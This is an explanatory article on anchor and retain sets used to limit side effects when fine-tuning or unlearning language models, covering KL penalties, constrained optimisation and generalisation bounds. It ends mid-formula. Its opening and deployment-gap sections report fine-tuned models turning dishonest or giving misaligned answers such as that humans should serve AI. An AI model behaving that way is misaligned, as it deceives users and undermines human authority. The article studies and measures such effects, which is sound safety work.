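# Anchor and Retain Sets: The Data Behind Side-Effect Constraints in Fine-Tuning

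## What are anchor and retain sets, and why does fine-tuning rely on them?

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained neural network on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Developers of large language models use it to teach a model a task, a tone or new facts, or to remove something from it. They usually want the rest of the model's behaviour to stay the same, but it often changes too. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models only to write computer code with security holes, and the models' behaviour also changed on matters unrelated to coding. According to Nature Asia's press summary of the paper, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time after fine-tuning, as intended. It also gave misaligned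 answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. One reply to a request for philosophical thoughts was that humans should be subservient to AI. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives other examples. A model trained on outdated bird names behaves as if it lived in the 19th century, and a set of business-skills examples made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Fine-tuning can also make a model lose knowledge. In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) taught language models a small number of altered facts, such as that a certain Antarctic glacier is in Asia. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models had high accuracy on the altered facts and almost zero on all the others.

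A target input is one on which the developer wants the model's behaviour to change, such as a request for code in the GPT-4o experiment. An off-target input is one on which the behaviour should stay the same, such as a philosophical question. A side effect is an unintended change on off-target inputs, measured against the reference model, which is the model before fine-tuning. The developer decides where to draw the border between target and off-target inputs, and it can be blurry. For example, a request to review somebody else's code for security holes could fall on either side.

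### Measuring change

At each step of writing, a language model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary (strictly every token, which is a word or a piece of one). To measure change, one can run the reference model and the fine-tuned model on the same input and compare the two lists of probabilities. The usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call it the most popular choice among unlearning objectives that work on whole output distributions. With p for the reference model's probabilities and q for the fine-tuned model's, the definition is

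KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) · ln( p(w) / q(w) ),

where the sum runs over every word w. The value is zero when the lists agree and has no upper limit.

Suppose a reference model has a vocabulary of two words, "yes" and "no", and gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037. Larger changes give the following values.

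| Fine-tuned model: "yes" | Fine-tuned model: "no" | KL from the reference (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.011 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.037 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.76 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99999 | 10.0 |

So a KL of 0.01 is a change few users would notice, while at 10 the model has almost stopped producing a word that it used to produce nine times in ten. Swapping p and q changes the result, which in the 0.8 example becomes 0.044 instead of 0.037. The KL for a whole answer is the sum or average of the values at each word.

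### The ideal requirement and its replacement

With a measure in hand, it is easy to write down what a developer would like:

minimise the task loss on target inputs, subject to KL(x) ≤ ε for every off-target input x.

Here KL(x) is the divergence between the two models on input x, and ε is the most change the developer will tolerate. This constraint is impractical to check because it applies to every input. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 different 20-word messages. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to run through a model. There is also no practical way to find the input with the largest divergence in a full-size language model without trying inputs one at a time. And because each training step changes the weights, the check would have to be repeated after every step.

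Even a much weaker requirement is hard to enforce. Zhu and colleagues worked with facts from a database, so they could list their off-target inputs. Their ideal version limits only the average rise in loss over all the training questions about unaltered facts. One of their two datasets has 1,282,567 training questions. They judged that enforcing the limit would take too much computation, and capped the distance that the weights could move instead.

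Checking only the inputs where trouble is likely would require a theory of where side effects turn up, and there is no agreed one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why narrow training data generalises so broadly. They can't test the competing accounts against one another because each rests on a different mix of data, models and training set-ups. People also predict side effects poorly by intuition. Ye and colleagues used automated search to build 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary training material but have side effects. On 64 of these datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a behaviour that the data induces in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model scored 86% on the same 64, so some prediction is possible. The search also favoured datasets whose effects are hard to foresee, so the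 researchers would probably score higher on everyday data. Still, the business-skills data behind the Opus 4.7 problem was everyday data, and Ye and colleagues consider the space of potential side effects too large to check.

What developers do instead is choose a finite number of off-target inputs, a₁ to aₙ, and limit the average change on those:

( KL(a₁) + KL(a₂) + … + KL(aₙ) ) / n ≤ ε.

The chosen inputs are the anchor set. Many methods add the average change on these inputs to the training loss as a weighted penalty rather than setting a hard limit, and some measure change by the loss on stored answers rather than by KL. All of these methods depend on a chosen sample.

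In unlearning, the anchor set is called the retain set. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model, such as private details about a person. The examples to be removed form the forget set. Ideally, one would retrain the model from scratch on everything else, but Qiu and colleagues consider this generally infeasible for large language models because there is so much data and outside auditors can't access proprietary datasets. Most methods therefore add a loss term for the retain set to the loss used for forgetting.

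"Retain set" has two meanings, which can mislead readers. Qiu and colleagues define it as all the training data outside the forget set. In *CURaTE*, Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) call that the retain split and reserve "retain set" for the small subset that methods train on in practice, because the whole split is too large to use.

Using a retain set doesn't guarantee that a model keeps what it should. Bae and colleagues compared several unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget made-up authors in successive rounds. They scored how closely the model's answers on the material to be kept matched the correct ones. The score started at 0.973. Gradient ascent, which trains only on the forget set, lowered it to 0.003 by the third round. Negative preference optimisation, here run with a retain set, held it at 0.815. But gradient difference, which adds a retain-set term to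 gradient ascent, ended at 0.000 and did worse than gradient ascent alone in the first two rounds. These are single runs, so small differences mean little, but the collapse to zero suggests that the loss used for forgetting can outweigh the retain term.

### Three gaps

Replacing "every off-target input" with an average over a sample opens three gaps, and side effects can sit in any of them.

The sampling gap is the difference between the sample and the distribution it was drawn from. Training repeatedly uses the same n inputs, so a model can match the reference closely on them while drifting on other inputs of the same kind. Rare kinds of input may be missing from the sample.

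Even a perfect sample represents only the distribution it was drawn from, and users may send something else, a problem called the deployment gap. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a clear example. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code was then trained on 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest examples, and its rate of misaligned answers on the standard test questions fell to nearly zero. When a system prompt about coding was placed before the same questions, the model showed substantial misalignment on 2 of the 8. Good behaviour on one distribution of prompts did not extend to prompts that resembled the original training data. The benign examples were used to repair the model after the narrow training rather than as an anchor set during it, but anchor sets face the same difficulty.

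There is also an averaging gap between the mean KL and the KL on each input. Suppose the anchor set has 1,000 prompts and the mean KL is 0.01, so the total is 10. Every prompt could have a KL of 0.01, which is the harmless change near the top of the table above. Or 999 prompts could be unchanged and the last could have a KL of 10, which is the bottom row of the table. A developer who looks only at the mean can't tell these cases apart. Recording the largest value as well would reveal the problem within the anchor set, but not on inputs outside it.

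More data mainly helps with the first gap. A million prompts from the wrong distribution leave the deployment gap as wide as before, and a larger n lets the KL on a single input be larger under the same mean. With 10,000 prompts, a mean KL of 0.01 allows a KL of 100 on one of them.

### From rehearsal to retain sets

The practice is much older than language models. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces the problem of forgetting to early work on small neural networks. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues guessed that forgetting would be mild, because the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found that networks trained on one set of data and then on another drastically forgot the first, even after a little training on the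 second. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than in people.

A network that forgets an old task while learning a new one can have room for both, since the same network can learn them together if their examples are mixed. In the 1990s, researchers therefore took up rehearsal, which mixes some of the old data into training on the new. In 1995 Robins tried a version without any old data, which he named pseudorehearsal. He fed the network random patterns and trained it to reproduce its earlier outputs on them. This worked reasonably well for fairly simple problems, but van de Ven and colleagues point out that for harder ones the inputs need to represent the earlier tasks.

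Deep-learning researchers later revived rehearsal as replay, commonly with a memory buffer that holds a limited number of past examples, and began to study which examples to keep. A close relative, functional regularisation, penalises changes in the network's outputs at selected inputs called anchor points. It keeps only the inputs and takes the answers from an earlier copy of the network, whereas replay keeps old inputs with their correct answers. Retain sets in unlearning use both approaches. Li and Hoiem showed in 2017 that the new task's own inputs can also serve as anchor points, which tends to work when old and new inputs have a similar structure but isn't guaranteed to work otherwise. Van de Ven and colleagues say that how best to choose anchor points is still largely an open question.

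That choice is harder for language models. When a network learns two tasks in turn, the first task is known and can be rehearsed, but a chat model has to preserve its behavior on anything a user might ask.

Against that range of possible inputs, current sets are small. Bae and colleagues give the sizes of the retain sets that existing methods needed in their experiments on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | To be forgotten | What the retain set holds | Examples |
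|---|---|---|---|
| RETURN | Selected details about 30 real people | Other questions about the same people | 150 |
| TruthfulQA | False answers to misleading questions | Generated look-alike questions with different answers | 817 |
| ScienceQA | Four school subjects, one after another | Questions on the remaining topics | 1,827 |
| TOFU | Invented authors | Questions about other invented authors | 3,800 |

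They cite these figures as a drawback of retain sets when arguing for their own method, which doesn't need one. The TOFU figure is doubtful because the same paper elsewhere says that retain set has 400 examples. Perhaps 400 is the portion used for scoring, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

If a certain kind of question makes up one in a thousand of the inputs a model receives, a random sample of 150 inputs has an 86% chance of containing none. The chance falls to 44% for a sample of 817 and about 2% for 3,800. If the kind makes up one in ten thousand inputs, even a sample of 3,800 has a 68% chance of missing it, yet a service with a million messages a day would receive about a hundred such questions daily. Real retain sets also aren't random samples of use. All 150 examples for RETURN concern the same 30 people, so they don't directly test whether the model can still do algebra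 or translate a letter.

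## How does the set enter the training objective?

The simplest way to use an anchor set is to mix it into the fine-tuning data and train as usual. This is interleaving, the present-day form of the rehearsal that researchers took up in the 1990s. With m task examples t₁ to tₘ and n anchors a₁ to aₙ, training minimises

( L(t₁) + … + L(tₘ) + L(a₁) + … + L(aₙ) ) / (m + n).

L is the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for language models: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the stored answer. Multiplying the whole expression by (m + n)/m doesn't move its minimum, and turns it into

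(mean task loss) + (n/m) × (mean anchor loss).

When anchors are mixed into the task data, the ratio of anchors to task examples determines the trade-off between them. With 1,000 task examples and 250 anchors, a rise in the mean anchor loss counts a quarter as much as an equal rise in the mean task loss. To give the anchors more weight, a developer has to add more of them or repeat the existing ones. Each anchor also needs a good answer, because the model trains on anchors exactly as it trains on task examples.

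Unlearning by gradient ascent needs separate terms for the forget set and the retain set. The loss has to rise on the forget set while staying low on the retain set, so plain mixing fails.

### A weighted penalty

The usual objective with two terms is

minimise (task loss) + λ × (anchor loss),

where the developer picks the weight λ before training. In unlearning the first term is the forget loss and the second the retain loss. The anchor loss can be cross-entropy on stored answers or the KL divergence from the reference model, and the two make different demands on the set.

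Cross-entropy compares the model's output with a given answer, so the developer has to supply a correct one. KL compares the model with an earlier version of itself, the reference model, so the developer needs only an input and some text to run both models over. That text can be a stored answer, a passage from a web page, or the reference model's own response. It doesn't have to be checked for errors, because the target at each position is the reference model's list of probabilities rather than the word that comes next. The developer can even use the fine-tuning inputs, which removes the need for a separate anchor set.

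The same change can lower the cross-entropy and raise the KL. Suppose the stored answer is "yes" and the two-word reference model again gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no". If fine-tuning moves "yes" up to 0.99, the cross-entropy falls from 0.105 to 0.010, while the KL rises from 0 to 0.144. The KL therefore penalizes as a side effect a change that the cross-entropy rewards as an improvement. If the reference model gets an anchor question wrong, cross-entropy on the right answer corrects the mistake, while KL preserves it.

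The KL penalty starts at zero, its minimum, so it has no effect until the model drifts, whereas cross-entropy starts above zero and affects the weights from the first step. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cross-entropy loss on the retain set is already low before unlearning begins, so holding it there would be enough. It also argues that pushing the loss lower risks overfitting to the retain set and interferes with forgetting.

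The paper's other objection, which applies to both penalties, is that the weight λ doesn't directly control the damage. It only sets how much the two losses count relative to each other. The model gets worse on the anchors if λ is too small, and barely forgets if λ is too large. (The paper reverses these two effects, at least for the formula it gives.) The developer finds out how much the model's behavior on the anchors changed only after training.

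The trade-off between the two terms can also go badly wrong when one of them has no lower bound. Gradient ascent minimises the negative cross-entropy on the forget set, which can fall without limit. At λ = 1, if the forget term falls by a further 20, the total loss still decreases even when the retain loss rises by nearly 20. This probably explains why gradient difference collapsed in the experiments of Bae and colleagues despite its retain term.

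### A limit, with a weight that moves

Entesari and colleagues replace the penalty with an explicit limit:

minimise (forget loss) subject to (mean retain loss) ≤ ε.

One proposal is to set ε, the limit on retain-set loss, a chosen percentage above the reference model's loss on that set. The developer then chooses how much damage to tolerate instead of choosing a weight, and the reference model meets the limit before training starts. However, because the allowance is a percentage, it permits a larger increase in loss on harder sets. With a 20% allowance, the loss can rise by 0.1 on a retain set where the reference loss is 0.5, but by 0.4 on a set with hard or noisy answers where the reference loss is 2.0.

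Gradient descent can't handle a limit directly, so they use a primal-dual method. "Primal" refers to the model's weights and "dual" to a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which plays the same part as the weight in the penalty but changes during training. Both act on one expression:

(forget loss) + λ × (mean retain loss − ε).

Training begins with a warm-up, in which λ keeps its starting value for a number of passes through the data. After that, each round draws a batch of forget examples and a batch of retain examples and makes two moves. The first is an ordinary gradient step on the model's weights that lowers the expression. The second updates the multiplier:

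new λ = max( 0, λ + η × (retain loss − ε) ),

where η is a step size. While the retain loss exceeds ε, λ grows, and each step on the weights puts more effort into the retain set. Once the loss drops below ε, λ shrinks. At zero the retain term disappears and training concentrates wholly on forgetting until the loss climbs over the limit again.

The following figures are made up to show the arithmetic. The reference retain loss is 0.50 and the allowance is 20%, so ε = 0.60. The multiplier starts at 1, and η is 0.5.

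| Round | Retain loss | Loss minus ε | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | +0.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | +0.15 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.16 | +0.08 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 1.28 |

In round 2 the loss is still rising because a multiplier λ of 1.10 is too small to stop it. λ starts to grow only after the model has exceeded the limit, and it keeps growing until the loss starts to fall. If the loss then stayed at 0.50, λ would need another 26 rounds to reach zero.

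Finding the best λ is guaranteed to solve the original problem, with its limit on the retain loss, if both losses are convex, meaning roughly that they have a single valley. The losses aren't convex in a neural network's weights, so Entesari and colleagues rely on large models being flexible enough to keep the gap between the two problems small. The published algorithm also estimates the retain loss from batches and stops after a set number of passes, without a final check that the loss on the whole retain set is within ε.

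They tested the method on TOFU, a benchmark of made-up authors, and on MUSE-News, where a model must forget some BBC news articles and keep others. With Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU, a combined score for answers on the retain set and other held-out questions rose from 0.628 before unlearning to 0.725 after. That is welcome if the aim is a useful model, but it also means that behaviour on the material to be kept changed. This can happen because a one-sided limit on the loss permits any change that doesn't raise the average.

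The method did worse on MUSE-News. With Llama 2 7B, the score for how well the model's answers about the retained articles match the correct ones fell from 0.555 to 0.397, lower than with any of the four competing methods. Either training ended without meeting the limit, or the loss is a poor measure of answer quality, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. The competing methods all used an untuned weight of λ = 1, so these experiments don't show that a limit works better than a well-chosen penalty.

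### Gradient Episodic Memory

Another way to enforce a limit is to check each step before taking it. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposes this for networks that learn a series of tasks. The network keeps some examples from earlier tasks in memory, and no step on the new task may raise the loss on them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested the method on variants of two standard small-image datasets.

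A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest. Training steps the opposite way. Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss and r the gradient of the loss on a stored example. A small step of size η against g changes the stored example's loss by about −η × (g · r), where g · r is the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. So the loss on the stored example stays level or falls if

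g · r ≥ 0,

and rises if the product is negative. In that case the method replaces g with the nearest vector that meets the condition. For a single stored example this has a simple formula:

g′ = g − ( (g · r) / (r · r) ) × r.

Take a network with only two weights, and let g = (2, 1) and r = (−1, 1). Then g · r = −2 + 1 = −1, so the step breaks the rule. With η = 0.1 it would cut the new task's loss by about 0.5 and raise the stored example's loss by about 0.1. Since r · r = 2, the correction is

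g′ = (2, 1) + ½ × (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5).

Now g′ · r = 0, so the stored example's loss doesn't change. The new task's loss still falls, but by 0.1 × (2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1.5) = 0.45 instead of 0.5, so protecting the stored example reduces progress on this step by a tenth. All of these changes in loss are approximations that hold for small steps.

Unlike the limit in the previous method, this rule does not let the loss on a stored example rise at all, however low it already is. The stored examples again need answers, because r is the gradient of a loss on an answer. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* describes a stricter related method, which steps only at right angles to the directions that matter for earlier tasks.

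### Choosing the stored examples

When each stored example adds one condition, choosing examples means choosing which conditions to keep. In *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning*, Aljundi, Lin and colleagues (2019) start from the full list of conditions, one for every past example, which together define a region of permitted update directions. A limited memory keeps only some of these conditions, so its region is at least as large, and any extra directions harm at least one example that was not stored. They therefore look for the subset that gives the smallest region.

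Suppose three past examples in the two-weight network have the gradients (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the memory holds only two. The third gradient is the average of the other two, so any direction that satisfies the first two conditions also satisfies the third. Keeping (−1, 1) and (1, 1) therefore leaves a 90-degree wedge of permitted directions, the same as keeping all three. Keeping either of the other pairs leaves a 135-degree wedge.

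The region is hard to measure in networks of realistic size, so as a substitute Aljundi and colleagues choose examples whose gradients point in directions as different as possible. In the example above, the gradients in the best pair are at right angles, while those in the other pairs are only 45 degrees apart. Aljundi and colleagues also give a version that takes less computation, for data that arrive one example at a time. It compares each new example's gradient with those of a few randomly drawn stored examples, and tends to discard stored examples that resemble others in the memory.

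The test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, split into five tasks of two digits each. A small network with a fixed-size memory learned the tasks in sequence. Average accuracy over three runs was as follows.

| Selection method | 300 stored | 400 stored | 500 stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.5% | 45.9% | 57.9% |
| Diverse gradients, full optimisation | 75.9% | 82.1% | 84.1% |
| Diverse gradients, cheap version | 82.6% | 84.6% | 84.8% |

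Three hundred well-chosen examples did far better than 500 random ones. But the gradients may matter less than the variety of the examples. A method that clusters examples by their features instead reached 75.8% with 300 stored, matching the full optimisation. Comparing gradients would also be much harder for language models than for handwritten digits, because a single example's gradient has billions of entries and comparing gradients across a large pool of candidates takes a lot of compute.

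In these experiments, Aljundi and colleagues trained on the stored examples alongside the new ones instead of using the projection, because projecting onto many conditions at once takes a lot of computation. They describe this as the soft form of the same constraint. The two methods gave similar results on a small subset of the digit tasks. Defining the constraints therefore helped mainly in choosing which examples to store.

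### Limits on how often, or on each one

The penalty and the single limit both control an average, which can stay low even when a few anchors get much worse. This problem is worse with cross-entropy than with KL. KL is never negative, but the cross-entropy loss on a stored answer can fall below its starting value, so improvements on easy anchors cancel out damage on others.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the number of damaged inputs instead. For each example in a set of safe answers to be preserved, let Δ be the current loss minus the reference model's loss. Their chance constraint is

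(share of examples with Δ > τ) ≤ α,

where τ is the largest acceptable rise and α the fraction of examples that may exceed it. A count like this gives gradient descent nothing to work with, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count the same. So they replace the count with the average of a ramp, max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0), which is always at least as large as the count it stands in for. Before each step they check whether the fine-tuning gradient would break the resulting condition, and if so they correct it with essentially the projection worked out above. While there is room to spare under the limit, a step may use up some of it.

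The main experiments use τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.05. With those numbers the ramp simplifies to 10 × Δ for examples that got worse and 0 for the rest, and the whole condition becomes

(average of the rises in loss, counting falls as zero) ≤ 0.005.

In practice, the method limits an average in which improvements can't offset damage. This guarantees that at most 5% of the examples it covers get worse by more than 0.1, but it sets no separate limit on how much a single example can get worse. The 5,000 safety examples may get worse by a total of 25, and one example could account for all of it.

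Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three open models on the 5,000 safe answers. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, half from a small task such as grade-school maths and half harmful requests with harmful answers. A classifier judged the models' responses to 700 held-out harmful prompts. These are the results on the maths task for Qwen-3.5-4B, the smallest of the three.

| Model | Responses flagged as harmful | Maths accuracy |
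|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning on the task | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| After plain fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| After fine-tuning with the chance constraint | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The constraint kept harm at about its starting level but removed most of the gain in maths. Harm also stayed steady for the other models and tasks, and the loss of accuracy was much smaller on the two text-classification tasks. However, a model that starts with a high level of harm stays at that level. Llama-3.1-8B began with 78.6% of its responses flagged, and after constrained fine-tuning the figure was between 77.6% and 79.4%.

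It is less clear that limiting the frequency of damage made the difference, because the main comparison lacks the natural control, a plain limit on average damage. In a separate check on one of the classification tasks, varying α between 0.01 and 0.2 produced no trend in harm, perhaps because even the loosest setting was strict.

One can also drop the tolerated fraction and put a limit on every anchor. The expression to minimise then has a separate multiplier λᵢ for each:

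(task loss) + ( λ₁ × (L(a₁) − ε) + … + λₙ × (L(aₙ) − ε) ) / n.

The update rule given earlier applies separately to each anchor's multiplier. In the earlier anchor set of 1,000 prompts, 999 are unchanged and one has a KL of 10, so the mean KL is 0.01. This set satisfies a limit of 0.05 on the mean, but with a limit of 0.05 on each prompt and η = 0.5, the changed prompt's multiplier rises by about 5 at every update, while the other 999 multipliers stay at zero. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, the multipliers reweight the data towards the points where the limit is hardest to satisfy.

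An anchor may be unable to satisfy its limit, for example because its stored answer is wrong. Its multiplier would then grow indefinitely, and training would distort the whole model to fit one bad example. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) therefore let each limit loosen by an amount determined during training, with a penalty for loosening that the developer sets. They fine-tuned small language models with limits on safety in instruction following, on preferences in function calling and on length in a re-ranking task. This reduced the worst violations and mostly preserved task performance.

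Only examples in the set have their own multipliers. *Learning Samples Importance* (Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro, 2026) trains a second, small network to predict the multiplier from the example, so it can also give values for examples outside the set. A multiplier estimates how much the main objective would worsen if the limit on that example were tighter. If the predictions are reliable, a developer could use them to identify which candidate anchors would change the outcome.

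The predictions were good on handwritten digits. When Boero and colleagues added limits on new digits with high predicted multipliers, the objective worsened more than when they added limits on random digits. Results were mixed on TOFU, their only test with a language model. Training with predicted multipliers worked as well as training with separate ones, with a KL from the original model of 0.084 on the retain set compared with 0.106. But on unseen examples, the ranking by predicted multiplier had essentially no correlation with the true ranking (−0.05). The network had some success at the easier task of predicting which limits would bind at all. Given one example whose limit binds and one whose limit doesn't, it gave the first the higher value about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

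### The reversed problem

The TOFU test turned the usual roles around. The limits applied to the forget examples, each of which had to reach a required degree of forgetting, and the objective was to preserve behaviour on the retain set. Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, work out this reversed problem for models that generate images. Write p for the reference model, q for the new model and u for the distribution of unwanted images. One of their versions is

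minimise KL(p ‖ q) subject to KL(u ‖ q) ≥ b,

where b sets how far the new model must move away from the unwanted images. The solution is to subtract a multiple of u from p and rescale. Suppose a model draws cats 50% of the time, dogs 30% and a copyrighted character 20%. Subtracting 0.15 from the character and rescaling gives 58.8%, 35.3% and 5.9%. Cats and dogs keep their ratio of five to three, which is about as gentle as forgetting can be.

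This formulation suits a developer who is legally required to remove something and wants to do as little damage as possible. Khalafi and colleagues report that, on a text-to-image model, it achieved the same degree of forgetting as methods that weight all the terms equally, with less deviation from the original model. Swapping the roles doesn't remove the need for a sample, because the formula compares whole distributions and the developer has to estimate KL(p ‖ q) during training from examples of what the model should keep.

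### What the methods have in common

Nearly all of these methods add a weighted sum of the anchors' gradients to the gradient of the task loss, then step against the result. They differ in how they set the weights.

| Method | Weight on an anchor's gradient | What each anchor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaving | The same as for a task example | Input and good answer |
| Penalty | Fixed in advance | Input and good answer, or any text if the loss is KL |
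| Limit on the average | One shared weight, which grows while the average is too high | As for the penalty |
| Gradient Episodic Memory | Zero unless the anchor's condition binds | Input and good answer |
| Chance constraint, at the settings tested | Zero unless the anchor's loss has risen and the step needs correcting | Input and safe answer |
| Limit on each anchor | One weight per anchor, which grows while that anchor exceeds its limit | As for the penalty |

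An off-target input outside the set has no term in the sum, but its loss can still rise or fall because all inputs share the same model weights. In the two-weight example, an input outside the set might have the gradient (1, −2). The original step against (2, 1) would have left its loss unchanged, since 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. The corrected step against (1.5, 1.5), which protects the stored example, raises its loss by about 0.15.

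## What does meeting the constraint on the set guarantee for other inputs?

If the mean KL on the anchor set is under its limit when training ends, that result covers only the n inputs in the set. To conclude anything about other inputs, a developer has to address the sampling, deployment and averaging gaps in turn.

### From the sample to its distribution

Most of the theory on the sampling gap comes from work on small classifiers. In *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers with limits on how often they make a particular prediction on a given dataset. One of these limits is on churn, the share of inputs on which a new model's prediction differs from the deployed model's. A churn limit is effectively an anchor constraint, since the deployed model acts as the reference model and the inputs need no labels.

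Their bound applies to linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of the input by a weight and add up the results. If the n inputs in a dataset are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

rate on the whole distribution ≤ rate on the n inputs + E / √n.

The rate here is the share of inputs that receive a positive (or a negative) prediction. A limit on such a rate that holds on the sample therefore holds on the distribution too, give or take E/√n. The quantity E is

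E = 1 + (4X² / c) × S + √( 8 × ln(4k/δ) ).

Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs because of the √n. The last term accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. In it, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and k is the number of datasets for which it has to hold at once. Both are inside a logarithm, so they add little to the margin. The middle term accounts for choosing the classifier after seeing the data. X is the length of the longest input vector, and c is the strength of a penalty on large weights. S is the sum of the coefficients in the objective and those in the constraints, with the constraint coefficients multiplied by a cap on the multipliers. A weak penalty or a high cap allows larger weights, which can let the classifier fit the quirks of these particular n inputs more closely.

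With one dataset and δ = 0.05, the two outer terms come to 6.9. They alone give a margin of 0.07 for 10,000 inputs, 0.22 for 1,000 and 0.57 for 150. The middle term is much larger. In one experiment on 32,561 census records, Goh and colleagues used a c of about 0.00003. Even if X and S are both just 1, E is then about 130,000 and the margin is about 720, although the share can't exceed 1. So the formula shows what the margin depends on, but it gives no guarantee about that classifier, let alone about a language model.

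Another difficulty is that KL has no upper limit. Suppose one input in 100,000 has a KL of 1,000. Such inputs add 0.01 to the true mean, but a random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 99% chance of containing none of them. Bounds of this kind need a quantity with a known range, so a developer would have to cap the KL at some value or count the inputs above a threshold.

### Why constraints overfit

Training searches for the weights that do best on the task among those that meet the limit on the sample. A looser limit would usually help the task, so the search tends to end exactly at the limit. It also favours weights whose side effects happen to be smaller on the sample than on the distribution.

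Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023) showed in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* that, for a model of fixed size and a large sample, the true average exceeds the limit about half the time if the losses are smooth, the best solution is unique and the limit binds. The excess is usually small. For example, with a limit of 0.05 on the mean KL, a standard deviation of 0.10 between prompts and 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.10/√1,000 ≈ 0.003, so the true mean will usually lie within a few thousandths of 0.05.

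Setting the target 1.645 standard errors below the limit, at 0.045 here, makes the true limit hold about 95% of the time. Xue and colleagues instead require the limit to hold under every modest reweighting of the sample, which is equivalent in large samples but easier to optimise. They tested this on the same kind of census data, where the task was to predict income with a limit on the difference between men and women. The plain method met the limit on test data about half the time, while theirs met it about as often as they had specified. Raising the frequency to 95% increased classification errors by about 2%.

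Setting a separate limit for each topic makes the problem worse. If ten independent limits each hold half the time, all ten hold about one time in a thousand. If each holds 95% of the time, all ten hold about 60% of the time.

Having a fixed model and a growing sample is also the favourable case. A language model may have a million times as many weights as there are anchors, and the problem already appears in much smaller models. Goh and colleagues limited churn for a classifier with about 30,000 weights, using about 55,000 unlabelled training examples. When the classifier made randomised predictions, as the theory assumes, churn was almost exactly on target in training but less so on held-out data, which they attributed to overfitting. With ordinary yes-or-no predictions, churn was well below all but the lowest target, so the gap between training and held-out data did no harm there.

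Meeting the constraints on the training data did not guarantee meeting them on the test data in a task from *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018). A small neural network had to decide whether two business descriptions refer to the same business. It had 19 constraints, including one for each of 16 countries requiring it to recognise at least 95% of the true matches. With the methods that enforce the actual counts, the worst violation ranged from 0 to 0.095 on the training data and from 0.075 to 0.19 on the test data. If the worst case is a country, 0.19 means that the network finds 76% of the matches instead of 95%. One version met every constraint in training but missed one by 0.09 on the test data. The constraints did help, since the worst violation without them was 0.24. Versions that replaced the counts with a smooth, stricter approximation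 generalised better but made more errors.

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues attribute gaps between training and test results to the small datasets behind some of the constraints. In their census task, one group had only 345 positive training examples. One method's worst violation there was 0.018 in training and 0.056 on test data, and the test figure was the same with no constraint. In their two largest tasks, with 420,000 and 1.28 million training examples, training and test performance were much closer. The number of examples behind each constraint is therefore what counts. If an anchor set of 10,000 prompts contains 40 legal questions, a constraint on legal questions rests on those 40.

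### Separate data for the multipliers

*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) proposes a remedy that fits the primal-dual training described earlier. The method splits the data in two, then updates the weights on the first part and the multipliers on the second.

With 1,000 anchors, for example, 500 would supply gradients and the other 500 would only determine how heavily the anchor loss counts. The second half would affect the model's weights through just one number per limit, which leaves little room for memorising those prompts.

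The bound reflects this. For m limits on losses between 0 and 1, with n examples in the second part, the average on those examples differs from the average on the distribution by less than

√( ( m × ln(10/s) + ln(2m/δ) ) / (2n) ),

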